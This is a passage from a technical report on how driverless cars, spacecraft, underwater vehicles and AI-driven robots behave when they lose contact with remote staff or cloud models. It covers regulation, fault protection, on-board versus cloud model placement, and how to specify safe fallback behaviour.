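A bigger omission is that the section on remote assistants sets no deadline for answering requests from the cars themselves. It requires each company to explain how it decides the number of agents on duty, but sets no minimum. A firefighter has a right to an answer within 30 seconds, while a car blocking a fire engine may wait in a queue indefinitely. A time limit for answering cars stopped in a traffic lane would address the cause more directly. Waymo would not disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars at the March hearing, so outsiders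 cannot judge whether it could meet such a limit.

The immobilisation reports have a similar weakness. They count a stop in an active traffic lane only if the car cannot continue and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. They omit a car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes, gets an answer from remote staff and drives away, which is how one would expect most of the longer waits for an overloaded team to end. The CPUC's older measure covers these waits much better because it includes any stop of two minutes or more that a car cannot end without outside help, but companies treat those figures as confidential. Waymo voluntarily released the total for 20 December, but the city still cannot see where the cars stood or for how long.

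For the stops that do count, the reports contain useful information. The company must give the place, time and duration, and state whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks. It must also state whether several of its cars were stuck within 50 metres of one another. Only this last item is aimed at fleet-wide failures, and it would miss many of them. Ten cars stuck at consecutive junctions, 100 metres apart, could block an entire avenue and appear in the data as unrelated events. A count of all the company's cars stuck in the city at the same time would be easy to add.

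The DMV also has better ways to respond. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it rarely did, but now it can order a company to run fewer cars or to avoid certain areas or hours. A limit on fleet size suits this problem well because a company with 20 remote assistants may be able to run 300 cars safely but not 1,000.

### Germany and the United Nations

German traffic law requires a driverless car to bring itself to a minimal risk condition if it loses its connection to its technical supervisor, a stricter rule than California's. A separate ordinance, which took effect on 1 December 2025 as a five-year trial, covers cars that a person steers remotely, so these cars must be able to stop safely without their driver.

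The German rule sets a fixed outcome, which is easier to enforce than a description. But it would not have solved the problem in San Francisco, where the connection apparently worked and the remote staff were busy. It could also cause a fleet-wide stop if a mobile network failed across a city, because hundreds of cars would have to end their trips and look for somewhere to stop in the same few minutes. A car that can still drive safely might do less harm by finishing its trip and then parking. The German rule is sensible for a small fleet, but a large one needs a more flexible rule, such as permission to continue to the nearest suitable parking place.

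The UN regulation on automated driving is not yet in force, and countries can object to it until the end of January 2027. In April, SAE pointed out a gap in the regulation's reporting item on unsafe stopping places. If the final text keeps that gap, a manufacturer could have 100 cars stopped on an elevated road without having to report them under that item.

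## What do spacecraft and underwater vehicles do when out of contact?

Spacecraft and underwater vehicles routinely spend hours or weeks out of contact, so their designers cannot assume that somebody will answer soon. In July 2011 a radio signal took about 16 hours to reach Voyager 1, NASA's most distant spacecraft, so its operators needed more than 32 hours to find out whether a command had worked, as Morgan explains in *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* (2011). JPL is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

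Radio contact is difficult underwater because radio waves hardly penetrate water. An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) has no pilot and no cable to a ship. It follows a mission its operators programmed beforehand or adapts to what it encounters, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *What Are Autonomous Underwater Vehicles?*.

### How a spacecraft enters safe mode

JPL's general rule is to automate the response to a fault only if people on Earth could not respond in time, or at all. When the Cassini spacecraft was at Saturn, a signal took about three hours to get there and back. If a valve had failed to close after Cassini pressurised its fuel tanks, the pressure could have become catastrophic before the first warning reached Earth.

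For many faults, the automatic response is safe mode, in which the spacecraft protects itself and stops its other work. Morgan describes the usual steps:

1. On-board software compares measurements, such as voltages, with set limits. Some checks require several bad readings in a row.
2. The spacecraft abandons its current list of commands and switches off everything it can do without.
3. It turns to an attitude that keeps its temperature safe and its power supply sufficient. A solar-powered spacecraft has to face its panels towards the Sun.
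4. It puts its radio into a known configuration, typically using a low-gain antenna. The antenna's wide beam makes pointing easier, but it carries very little data.
5. It waits for instructions.

Because the configuration is known, engineers can look for the spacecraft on the right frequency and at the right data rate before they know what went wrong. Air traffic controllers want drones to be predictable for the same reason.

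Cassini had to be able to stay safe for two weeks without help. That was long enough on the way to Saturn, but once there it needed three small course corrections on every orbit, and a long recovery could have taken it off its route. Much of the delay came from the radio, which sent only 5 bits per second in safe mode. At that rate, a 1,000-character message takes about 27 minutes. Engineers added a step that switched to the main antenna after an hour in safe mode, which cut the time for such a message to about 4 seconds.

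Cassini entered safe mode six times between its launch in 1997 and late 2010. Morgan attributes two of these to operator error and two to cosmic rays. Juno, which orbits Jupiter, had four unplanned safe modes after arriving in 2016 and recovered fully from each, according to SwRI's *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode*.

This is a good record, but safe mode can fail, as the Fire Scout helicopter's lost-link procedure did. In February 2026 the European Space Agency's (ESA) Coronagraph spacecraft lost its orientation and did not enter safe mode. ESA regained contact only weeks later, according to the IET's *ESA regains contact with Sun-observing spacecraft after month-long radio blackout*. A glitch in the fault-protection system ended the mission of Otter, a spacecraft from the American company Starfish Space, according to Boyle (2026) in *Starfish Space loses contact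 with its Otter spacecraft, ending satellite inspection mission*.

### When a spacecraft cannot afford to wait

A spacecraft arriving at a planet must usually fire its engine to slow down and enter orbit. If it shuts the engine off and waits for instructions, it may fly past the planet. Morgan says the spacecraft must be able to proceed through such events without interference from faults. Before Cassini's arrival in 2004, engineers therefore prepared backups that would take over automatically from parts that might fail during the burn. If one helium valve stuck closed, the spacecraft would switch to another and continue. No faults occurred during the burn.

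A software glitch cut short BepiColombo's burn at Mercury on 21 November 2026, and operators found the European-Japanese spacecraft in safe mode when its signal returned after a scheduled loss of contact, according to ESA's *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge*. It had achieved only about 77% of the planned change in velocity, as Tangermann reports in *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage Like All Those Banks* (2026). It still reached a stable orbit, probably helped by approaching more slowly than most planetary missions do, since the same shortfall on a faster approach could have ended the mission.

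### The command-loss timer

A spacecraft with a broken receiver may pass all its other checks. The only sign of trouble is that no commands arrive, which also happens when nobody has sent any.

Engineers prepare spacecraft for lost contact by adding a command-loss timer, a much longer version of a drone's timeout. Cassini's counted down from several days, and each command from Earth reset it. If it reached zero, the spacecraft would begin a programmed search for a working radio path, on the assumption that it could no longer receive commands.

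Cassini would first switch to a spare oscillator, enter safe mode and point its main antenna at the Sun. This also pointed the antenna roughly at Earth, which always appears fairly close to the Sun from Saturn. After 15 hours without a command, Cassini would start swapping radio parts, pausing for five to seven hours after each group of changes. The pauses gave operators time to try each new configuration despite the signal delay. After about 5 days and 20 hours, it would switch to its backup computer and repeat the search until a command got through.

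The search is useful because the spacecraft does not have to work out which part has failed, as long as one of the combinations works.

NASA's twin STEREO spacecraft, which study the Sun, had a cruder timer with a fixed setting of 72.332 hours. When it expired, it shut down the instruments, rebooted the computers and radio, and switched off the star tracker, a camera that works out the spacecraft's orientation from the stars. Engineers had chosen about three days to suit the period just after launch, when the spacecraft might need frequent course corrections. *STEREO Superior Solar Conjunction Mission Phase*, by Ossing, Wilson and colleagues, reports that nobody could change or disable the timer afterwards.

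Neither spacecraft's timer expired for almost eight years. By then, their orbits would soon take them behind the Sun, where they would be out of contact for months and the timer would reset them every three days. The ground simulator could not fully reproduce such a reset, so the team tested it on the spacecraft.

STEREO Ahead passed its test in July 2014. On 1 October, STEREO Behind reset on schedule and its signal reappeared, but it vanished again a few minutes later. Ossing and colleagues reconstructed the likely cause from the recorded signal. The star tracker was slow to find the stars, so the spacecraft switched on a backup set of gyroscopes. One of these failed and gave a false rotation reading. The software probably corrected for this false rotation, spinning the spacecraft away from the Sun and draining its battery. Contact resumed on 21 August 2016, according to NASA, but the agency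 could not return the spacecraft to service.

STEREO Ahead's fixed timer reset the spacecraft 35 times while it was behind the Sun, and it survived and went back to work. But the silence was planned and the radio was not broken, so the resets had nothing to repair. With an adjustable timer, the operators could have extended the countdown beforehand. A fixed timer has the advantage that faulty software cannot switch it off, but a setting that suits the first weeks of a mission may be a poor one eight years later.

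A command-loss timer saved Voyager 2 in April 1978. The spacecraft had automatically switched to its backup receiver, which turned out to be damaged. Operators switched it back to the main receiver, which soon failed completely, leaving Voyager 2 unable to receive anything. *Voyager Telecommunication*, a JPL chapter, explains that the timer's program selected the damaged backup again seven days later. That receiver picks up commands only within about 100 hertz of the right frequency, compared with about 100,000 for a healthy one, and the right frequency shifts with small changes in temperature. Operators have had to work around both problems ever since.

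Each Voyager also carries a stored program for permanent loss of contact with Earth. If four rounds of the search fail, the program starts, and the spacecraft continues to collect measurements and send them to Earth until it stops working. It can do this for years without endangering anyone.

Sometimes the people on the ground have to restore contact. In July 2025 ESA's Juice spacecraft lost contact with Earth on its way to Jupiter, although all its systems were healthy. Its radio amplifier was off because a software timer that restarts every 16 months had done so at the exact moment when another function was using it. The next automatic reset was 14 days away, too long to wait before a flyby of Venus. ESA's *Juice team resolves anomaly on approach to Venus* (2025) describes how operators instead sent commands towards Juice's expected position without knowing whether it would receive them.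 They had to wait 22 minutes after each attempt for a possible reply, and restoring contact took almost 20 hours.

### How a rover works through its plan

A Mars rover spends most of its time carrying out a plan its operators have already sent. They typically plan one Martian day at a time, or several days at once to cover a weekend. The plan lists actions such as taking photographs, using the arm and driving, and specifies when or under what conditions the rover may start each one. Before the next planning session, the rover sends back images and measurements, usually through a spacecraft orbiting Mars.

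The operators decide which actions depend on something they have not yet seen. Suppose they want the rover to drive 30 metres to a rock and drill into it. They can usually authorise the drive from today's images, but they do not know exactly where the rover will stop or whether one wheel will be resting on a loose stone. They therefore wait for new images before authorising the drilling. Weather measurements do not depend on the rover's exact position, so the rover can take them after the drive without further approval.

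The order of the actions matters too. If the rover is already beside an interesting rock, operators usually schedule the arm work before the drive, because driving makes their information about the rover's surroundings out of date.

Each drive also has limits, such as a maximum tilt, a maximum motor current and a latest finishing time. If the rover exceeds one, it stops and skips whatever depended on the drive. It can still do the rest of the day's work, as long as it keeps enough energy for the night and the next contact. These limits reduce the danger but do not remove it. NASA's Spirit rover became trapped in soft sand in 2009 and stopped communicating in March 2010.

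How far ahead to plan depends on how predictable the surroundings are. Cassini's operators wrote command sequences for eight to ten weeks at a time, because they could calculate where the spacecraft and Saturn's moons would be. A rover needs shorter plans because it soon reaches ground that nobody has examined closely.

What operators can authorise also depends on how much data comes back. In November 2026, faults disabled both of the Perseverance rover's relay radios. The rover paused its science work and communicated directly with Earth, according to Jspace News' *Perseverance and Mars Odyssey halt science over faults* (2026). A direct link is much slower than a relay through an orbiter. With fewer images to plan from, operators would probably have to authorise shorter drives.

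### How an underwater vehicle aborts its mission

A leak or a failing battery is a reason for an AUV to abort its mission, but losing contact usually isn't, because the mission is planned with periods out of contact.

An AUV usually responds by surfacing. A slightly buoyant AUV can use its motor and fins to stay down, so it floats up if the motor stops. It may also carry drop weights, which it can release to rise faster, as Marine Technology News' *Exploring Under The ice (& Keeping your AUV in one piece)* explains. After dropping them, it generally cannot dive again until somebody fits new ones. At the surface, it can find its position by satellite, report it by radio and flash a light for the recovery crew.

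Impossible Metals, a company that builds robots to collect minerals from the seabed, describes several backups for its own design:

- If a sensor detects a leak, the robot makes an emergency ascent.
- If it does not rise, it releases the load in its hopper.
- If it has no power to do that, a fuse corrodes and releases the load after about a week and a half.
- A beacon with its own power supply sends out pings if it loses communication with the rest of the robot.

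The fuse is slow, but it works without a computer, so software faults like those that stopped Juice's transmissions and ended Otter's mission could not affect it.

Surfacing is the wrong response under ice. The vehicle ends up pressed against the underside of the ice, where it cannot use radio or satellite navigation, and if it has dropped its weights it may be unable to get away. Its operators may not know where it is and will probably not get it back, according to Marine Technology Magazine (2020). In unexplored areas, the safest way out may be the way the vehicle came, even if other routes are shorter, because it has just found that route passable.

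A vehicle can go back only if its motor and navigation still work. Autosub-2, a British AUV, was about 14 kilometres from the edge of the Fimbul Ice Shelf in Antarctica when its emergency beacon signalled an abort. At 1.5 metres per second, it would have needed more than two and a half hours to reach open water. It never returned. *AUVs Under Ice*, in Marine Technology News, describes how the loss led researchers to model the risk of such failures before later missions.

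Even the route a vehicle took in under the ice may close. Near the coast of Alaska, wind and currents can push ice towards the shore and build ridges that extend tens of metres below the surface, as Plueddemann, Kukulya and colleagues describe in *Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations Beneath Coastal Sea Ice*.

Surfacing near ships is dangerous because a ship may move overhead while the AUV is rising. An AUV that rises from 100 metres at 1 metre per second takes 100 seconds, and in that time a ship travelling at 20 knots covers about a kilometre. The crew may not notice a small vehicle floating low in the water, and a large ship cannot turn or stop quickly. An AUV that is flooding has to surface at once, but one with a minor fault could listen for propellers and wait at depth, or travel to a surfacing area away from the shipping lane.

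### Which of these methods work among people?

Spacecraft and underwater vehicles can hold a stable state without help, carry out work people approved in advance, and try to restore contact or reveal their location. A robot in a hospital or on a pavement could use all of these methods, but some would need major changes.

Waiting in a stable state is the hardest of these behaviors to copy. Cassini could wait for two weeks because it was in nobody's way and had a steady power supply. Waiting mainly sets back a spacecraft's own mission, but a delivery robot that stops in a hospital corridor may harm a patient by blocking their bed, and the robot's battery runs down in the meantime. The robot may therefore have to move somewhere else first, such as an alcove, and it needs enough working perception on board to do so safely.

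For a robot that loses contact, a spacecraft entering orbit is often a better example than a spacecraft in safe mode. A robot that loses its link halfway across a road should usually finish crossing, just as Cassini would have switched valves and continued its burn. The designer has to identify such actions beforehand and make sure the robot can complete them without help.

Advance approval works for much shorter periods around people, because a corridor can change in seconds, whereas rocks on Mars will almost certainly be in the same place tomorrow. A hospital could still authorise a robot to take a box to a particular ward, provided the robot checks for people and obstacles throughout the trip. As with the rover, if a nurse would need to see how one step turned out before approving the next, the robot should not take the next step while it is out of contact.

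A robot can more easily copy the ways these vehicles try to restore contact. It can try a second mobile network or restart its modem without affecting anybody. But it should not reboot everything, as the STEREO spacecraft did, while it is balancing or helping a patient to stand. The radio therefore needs to be separate enough from the movement controllers to restart without them. The robot also should not roam a crowded building looking for a better signal.

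A company with 1,000 robots could not give each one the 20 hours of attention that Juice received. It would need to automate most of the recovery and give people nearby a safe way to move a stopped robot by hand.

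## How much of the robot's model should run on board?

The Cassini spacecraft could look after itself for two weeks because it carried every program it needed. A robot in a kitchen or warehouse may not be able to, because the AI model that chooses its movements can be too large for its onboard computer. What the robot can do during an outage depends heavily on how much of the model its designers put on board.

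Many of these robots use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. The openly available OpenVLA has about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), according to *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026). In *VLA-ULAP*, Cao, Oi and colleagues (2026) built an on-board movement predictor with about 7.4 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many.

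### On board, in the cloud or split

A designer can run the whole model on the robot, run it all in a data centre, or divide the work between them.

| | All on board | All in the cloud | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Limited by the robot's computer | Usually the highest, while the link works | Can be close to the cloud's, while the link works |
| Delay | No network delay, but a large model runs slowly | Fast computing plus the network delay | Some of each |
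| Power used by the robot | High for a large model, tiny for a small one | Low, apart from the radio | In between |
| Privacy | Images can stay on the robot | Images leave the robot | Images, or data computed from them, leave the robot |
| When the link fails | The model keeps working | The model's instructions stop | Depends on whether the on-board part can work alone |

The delay matters because a robot arm often needs a new movement about 30 times a second, or one every 33 milliseconds. A round trip to a remote model takes around 100 milliseconds or more. Physical Intelligence timed one at 139 milliseconds, during which such an arm would need about four new movements.

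Moving the model on board removes the network delay but can still make the robot slower. Cao and colleagues cite measurements in which π0.5, a VLA model from Physical Intelligence, takes 76 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card and 458 on a Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's computer for robots. At 458 milliseconds, the robot is nearly 14 movements behind. Jiang and Clemons (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, therefore calculate the delay of each arrangement from both the hardware and the network. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) instead measures the whole time from camera image to movement, on a Thor and on a computer with an AMD chip.

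Power is the other obstacle. The desktop card can draw up to 450 watts and the Thor up to 130. Even if the robot never moved, a 500 watt-hour battery could run the Thor at full power for less than four hours and the desktop card for just over one hour. The small predictor uses 0.122 joules per prediction on top of the computer's idle power, or about a quarter of a watt at two predictions a second. Sending one camera image over Wi-Fi can take more energy than one of these predictions.

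Tahir and Parasuraman describe a compromise called edge computing, in which servers near the robots, for example in the same factory, do the heavy computation. This shortens the delay compared with using a distant data centre, and the robots can keep working if the factory's internet connection fails. But they still need the local radio network, so a fault in the factory's Wi-Fi cuts them off from the servers.

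### What fits on the robot

In June 2025 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics On-Device, a VLA model that runs on board two-armed robots. *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, 2025) compares it with the company's larger flagship model. In Google's tests with unfamiliar scenes, instructions and movements, the flagship succeeded in 60 to 75% of attempts, the on-board model in roughly 52 to 74%, and the best earlier on-board model in 11 to 36%.

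The gap was clearer when Google adapted the models to seven delicate tasks, such as zipping up a lunch box, with fewer than 100 demonstrations. The flagship succeeded about 80% of the time and the on-board model about 68%, so a robot that switched to the on-board model would fail about one time in three instead of one in five. That failure rate is tolerable for folding clothes, where the robot can try again, but not for pouring hot water.

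Newer models also run on robot computers. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (*ActECC*, 2026) ran π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 entirely on Jetson computers, and each needed 7 to 8 gigabytes of memory. Models of this size therefore fit in memory, and the main constraints are now speed and power.

The much smaller predictor from Cao and colleagues is closer to a backup than a replacement. It predicts the robot's next short sequence of movements from the current camera images and the robot's joint positions and most recent movements. In normal operation it alternates with a large remote model on a fixed schedule, and the remote model always runs first.

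The team tested this on 40 simulated tabletop tasks, with 2,000 runs per setting. GR00T N1.7, a remote model with 3 billion parameters, succeeded in 93% of runs by itself. When the predictor replaced about half of the calls to GR00T, success fell to 88.5%. When the predictor did everything after GR00T's opening movements, success fell to 78.2%.

That last setting closely resembles losing the link just after the robot starts work. The robot still finishes most tasks, but it fails about three times as often. It would probably do worse on an unfamiliar task, because the team trained the predictor on successful runs of the same 40 tasks, though from different starting positions. In a separate test with chains of five instructions, heavy use of the predictor did more harm later in the chain, probably because small errors accumulated.

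A small model can also outperform a large one when the scene changes quickly. In two simulated tasks with moving obstacles, each answer from the remote model arrived three movements late. Letting the predictor make half of the decisions raised success from 77.5% to 88.5% in one task and from 50% to 65.5% in the other. When a real robot arm had to put a ball in a bowl and a glue stick in a cup, the predictor and GR00T together succeeded in 143 of 150 trials, compared with 135 for GR00T alone, and needed about 70% fewer remote calls per success. But Cao and colleagues warn that the predictor is "not a safety controller" and that robots near people need separate safeguards.

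### How long can a robot act without the cloud?

A robot with no on-board model at all can still continue briefly, because most VLA models output their movements several at a time, in action chunks. If a chunk has H steps and the robot carries out f steps per second, the chunk lasts H/f seconds. If the robot requests the next chunk after step s, the answer has to arrive within

(H − s)/f

seconds, or the robot runs out of instructions. A chunk of 50 steps at 50 steps per second lasts 1 second. If the robot sends its request at step 20, it has 30 steps left, so the answer must arrive within 0.6 seconds. With a reliable round trip of 139 milliseconds, it could wait until step 43.

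Waiting that long leaves no time for a slow reply. Requesting early is safer, but the new chunk relies on an older image and may replace movements that were still good. Either way, a chunk can cover a dropout of a few tenths of a second but not an outage of a minute.

Longer chunks would let the robot keep moving for longer during an outage, but it would be acting on increasingly old observations. How quickly a chunk goes out of date depends on how the robot is moving. Zheng and colleagues define a chunk's usable range as the longest part the robot can carry out before its hand strays too far from where a newly computed plan would have taken it. Their system, ActECC, estimates this range from the planned speed and acceleration. If the limit is 5 centimetres and the estimate ignores acceleration, an arm moving at 50 centimetres per second reaches the limit in a tenth of a second, while one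 moving at 5 centimetres per second takes one second.

ActECC then waits as long as it safely can before sending the next request. It chooses the longest wait w for which

w + D + m ≤ T

where D is the expected time to obtain and install a new chunk, m is a safety margin and T is the remaining usable time. With 0.6 seconds of usable time, an expected delay of 0.25 and a margin of 0.1, the robot can wait for 0.25 seconds. If the network slows down, D grows and the robot sends its request sooner.

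The team at Peking University tested ActECC in simulation, with a Jetson as the robot's computer and an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor as the server. The server ran most of the model, and the Jetson generated the final movements. With the π0.5 model and a Jetson Thor, ActECC averaged 11.8 remote calls per run, compared with 21.4 for a system that always used the same number of steps from each chunk. The average time per movement was 186 milliseconds rather than 240, and the average distance from a human expert's path was 61 millimetres rather than 66. It is unclear how much those 5 millimetres matter, because the team didn't measure how often the robot completed its task.

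The usable range is also a good basis for a timeout on a robot that may lose its link, since it is shorter when the arm moves faster. But the robot must begin its fallback before the range runs out. If the arm has 0.6 seconds of usable movement left and needs 0.2 seconds to slow down smoothly, it should start braking after 0.4 seconds. Otherwise it may stop abruptly while holding a full pan.

### Cutting one network in two

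A designer can also cut a single model in two. A neural network consists of layers, each of which passes its results to the next. The robot can compute some of the layers and a server the rest, with the intermediate results crossing the link. The total delay is then

robot's computing time + data sent ÷ bandwidth + server's computing time

and the best place to cut is wherever this sum is smallest, within the load that the server can accept.

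The best cut can change from one moment to the next. In an example from *RoboECC* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the robot sends 102 kilobytes at the original cut, which takes 9.9 milliseconds at 10 megabytes per second but 99.6 milliseconds if the bandwidth drops to 1 megabyte per second. At a different cut, the robot sends only a quarter as much data, which takes 24.9 milliseconds on the slow link. Moving the cut therefore saves about 75 milliseconds, with almost no change in computing time.

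RoboECC finds the initial cut by estimating how long each layer takes on each machine. While the robot works, a small neural network predicts the bandwidth a moment ahead, and the system shifts the cut if the predicted change is large. Both machines keep a copy of the layers around the cut, because sending layers across the network would take far too long. This takes up about 386 megabytes per layer.

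The team ran OpenVLA in simulation with two Jetson models and an A100 server, repeating each task ten times. Its results give the average delay per step in milliseconds:

| Arrangement | With a Jetson Orin | With a Jetson Thor |
|---|---|---|
| All on board | 1,119 | 629 |
| Fixed split, about half on each side | 923 | 587 |
| RoboECC | 354 | 300 |
| All in the cloud | 151 | 151 |

RoboECC is two to three times as fast as running everything on board, but running it all in the cloud is faster still. The reported cloud time is probably too low, because it equals the server's computing time and seems to leave out the network. The split arrangements each took 110 to 125 milliseconds beyond their computing time. If the cloud arrangement needed about as much extra time, its total would be around 270 milliseconds, still less than RoboECC's. The split does lighten the load on the company's server,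 which holds 12.1 gigabytes of the model instead of 14.1, but that seems a small benefit for the extra complexity.

Splitting a model between a robot and a server does little for a robot that loses its link completely. The robot cannot produce a movement from its share of the layers, so it can do none of its job during the outage. RoboECC cannot move the whole model onto the robot, because it keeps only a few of the server's layers on board.

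The robot needs an on-board part that works without fresh results from the server. The small predictor can do this because the system divides decisions, rather than network layers, between the robot and the server. Peng and colleagues instead train the on-board part to combine the current camera image with old results from the cloud, though they say that a long disconnection still requires a local fallback policy.

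### Choosing where to send a request

Wireless coverage varies from place to place, so a mobile robot can also plan where it will be when it needs the cloud. *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (Liu, Ohsita and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that drives to one waypoint while a remote model computes the next.

If the waypoint is 5 metres ahead and the robot drives at 0.22 metres per second, it will arrive in about 23 seconds. If the upload, the model and the reply take 7 seconds in total, the robot has to send its request within the first 16 seconds, or about 3.5 metres, to have an answer by the time it arrives. It needs a good enough signal both where it sends the request and where it will be when the answer is ready.

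The researchers gave the robot a map of signal strength. The robot uses the map to find points ahead where it could send the request, and rejects any that would add more than 4 seconds to the trip. It also checks that it could reach another place with signal after the answer should be ready and before the robot gets to the waypoint. It then picks the remaining point that adds the least travel time.

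The team at the University of Osaka tested this in simulation, using Wi-Fi measurements from a real building. A stand-in for the remote model took about 6 seconds to answer each request. The team ran each method 55 times at each of three waypoint spacings, and the ranges below cover all three spacings.

| How the robot sends requests | Runs that reached the goal | Requests that failed |
|---|---|---|
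| Stops at each waypoint, then asks | 33–42% | 44–49% |
| Asks at intervals of at least 10 seconds | 78–98% | 7–19% |
| Asks early enough, but wherever it happens to be | 66–91% | 14–19% |
| Asks early from a chosen place | 95–100% | Under 1% |

Stopping to ask, the most obvious fallback, did worst, probably because some waypoints had hardly any signal. If this robot stops at one of them and keeps asking, it may never get an answer and so stay stuck there permanently.

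Keeping the robot to areas with good coverage was also unreliable. Under the strictest version of that rule, no run succeeded at the shortest waypoint spacing, mostly because the next waypoint lay outside the permitted area. The robot did better when it could drive through a dead spot, as long as it had sent its request beforehand. Spacecraft operators similarly send a plan before a scheduled loss of contact. A short detour to a known place also disturbs bystanders much less than roaming in search of a signal.

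The simulation made planning easier than it would be in a real warehouse, because the robot planned with the same unchanging map that determined its simulated signal. In practice, a stack of metal shelving can create a dead spot overnight. Liu and colleagues leave changing maps to future work, along with a local fallback for when the robot can't find a suitable place to ask.

### A backup model needs its own minimum

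If a robot switches to a smaller model, its designer has to know that the model is good enough for the task, not just that it runs. *Formalization and quantitative metrics for functional stability of edge computing systems* (Bychkov, 2026) gives the example of a roadside unit, a computer beside a road that interprets sensor data for passing vehicles. The unit normally uses a cloud model with an accuracy of 0.96, but switches to a compressed local model with an accuracy of 0.87 if the connection fails. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

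The unit then makes 13 errors in 100 instead of 4. This is acceptable only if it meets the minimum accuracy for the application, which Bychkov sets at 0.85. At 0.87, the local model just passes. If the minimum were 0.90, it would not be an adequate fallback, and the unit would have to warn vehicles to stop relying on it. Without a stated minimum, an engineer who saw the unit still producing answers could easily assume it was accurate enough.

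A margin of 0.02 is also very thin. Bychkov points out that slight sensor noise, or a gradual change in conditions since training, could push the local model below the minimum. He rates each design from 0 to 1 on how well it withstands and recovers from disturbances. If the only disturbance is a lost connection, the local model alone scores 1.00, the combination 0.945 and the cloud alone 0.40. If the rating also covers disturbances that reduce accuracy, the local model alone falls to 0.40 and the combination stays at 0.945.

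The combination's high score depends on the cloud model being available to correct the local model's errors. But heavy rain can blur a camera and weaken a radio link at the same time, leaving the robot with only its local model when that model is least accurate. The designer should therefore measure the local model's accuracy in conditions where the link tends to fail, not on an average day.

The switch takes time as well. Bychkov allows 50 milliseconds, but counts from the moment the unit detects the failure. If detection takes a second, the gap is 1.05 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 15 metres in that time. By his formula, the combination's score would then drop from 0.945 to about 0.59. The unit could close most of the gap by running the local model all the time. That takes more power, but it also lets engineers compare the two models every day, so they can find problems before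 an outage.

Developers can easily set up a backup model without setting a minimum standard for its performance. Automatika Robotics' tutorial *Runtime Robustness* shows how to make a robot switch from a remote language model to a small local one when a call fails. The switch takes only a few lines of code, none of which check whether the local model can do the task. A robot may need a separate minimum for each task, because a model that reliably notices a person in a corridor may still confuse two medicine bottles. Until the link returns, the robot should not attempt tasks for which the backup falls below the minimum.

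### Does an on-board model solve the problem?

If a robot has lost only its remote model, a good enough on-board model solves the problem. But if the same link also connected the robot to a supervisor, the on-board model lets it keep working with nobody able to stop it. A robot that depends entirely on the cloud runs out of instructions within a second or so. An on-board model removes that limit, so the designer has to set another limit on how long the robot can keep working unsupervised.

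A disconnected robot may also lose some safety checks. Parada explains that Google handles semantic safety (whether an instruction is sensible and harmless) through its Live API and leaves physical safety to low-level controllers. The Live API is an online service, so a robot that loses its network might still be able to pour bleach into a drinking glass without spilling any, but no longer have the check that should make it refuse. Google recommends testing the complete system for such weaknesses, and that testing should include runs with the network switched off.

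*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, ranks robots from 0 to 5 by how much they still need people. At level 3, a person need not watch constantly but must step in on request within a set time. A robot at this level that loses its link cannot count on that help, however good its on-board model is. At level 4, the robot handles long tasks by itself and people deal with exceptions later, so it could carry on without the link. However, the survey finds no evidence that any robot has worked unattended at level 4 for long periods across a broad, properly tested range of tasks.

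For now, the possible harm from an uncorrected mistake should determine what a robot is allowed to do offline, even if a good on-board model makes it capable of more. A hospital robot with such a model could reasonably finish delivering a box of bandages during an outage, if simple on-board safety controls can still stop it before it hits anyone. It should not accept a new request to help a patient out of bed.

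## How can safe fallback behaviour be specified?

"Finish the current delivery, but do not lift any patients" is a sensible rule for a hospital robot that has lost its link, but it is too incomplete to implement. An engineer would also need to know when the link counts as lost, what the robot should do if the ward door is shut, and when it can take new work.

A usable specification has five parts. For a wheeled robot that carries boxes between wards, they might look like this:

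1. Triggers. If the newest instruction from the remote model is more than half a second old, the robot switches to its on-board model. If it has also heard nothing from its supervisor for 10 seconds, it enters offline mode.
2. Permitted actions. In offline mode the robot may carry the box it already holds along mapped corridors, at no more than 0.5 metres per second. It may not use lifts or pick anything up.
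3. Order of fallbacks. If the robot cannot finish the delivery within ten minutes, it drives to the nearest free alcove. If it cannot reach one, it stops beside the wall, away from doors.
4. Final stable state. The robot stands with its brakes on and leaves enough room for a bed to pass.
5. Conditions for resuming. The link has worked for 30 seconds, the robot has confirmed its position, and the supervisor has confirmed where the box should go.

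Each trigger also needs a deadline for the response. For every condition the robot monitors, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends writing down the signal, its update rate, the threshold, the response, its deadline and who may resolve the event. The update rate matters because a robot that reads its tilt sensor once a second can't rely on it to detect a half-second fall in time to respond.

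The fallbacks are ordered, like the solar telescope's four levels, and each should need less working equipment than the one before. In the hospital example, reaching either the alcove or the wall requires working wheels and a map, so the last fallback should be something like spring-loaded brakes that close when the power fails.

The ladder also needs a bottom rung that is acceptable everywhere the robot might use it. *EARS-Info* (2026) describes a team of exploring robots whose software allows at most five steps in a row without communication and replaces any move that breaks its rules. If no permitted move is left, the robot stays where it is, although staying may also break a rule.

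### A plan that needs nobody else

The central requirement is that the machine must always have a plan that it can carry out with on-board resources alone and that ends in a minimal risk condition. The link may fail at any moment, including when the machine is halfway across a road.

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, set out mathematics that fits this requirement well. Let C be the set of acceptable states, where a state includes the machine's position, speed and battery charge. Let M be the part of C in which the machine can remain without help. At time t, the machine meets the requirement if it holds a plan of some length T for which

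x(s) ∈ C for every s from t to t + T, and x(t + T) ∈ M

where x(s) is the machine's state at time s if it follows the plan and receives no further messages. A drone hovering on a nearly flat battery is in C but not in M, because it cannot stay there.

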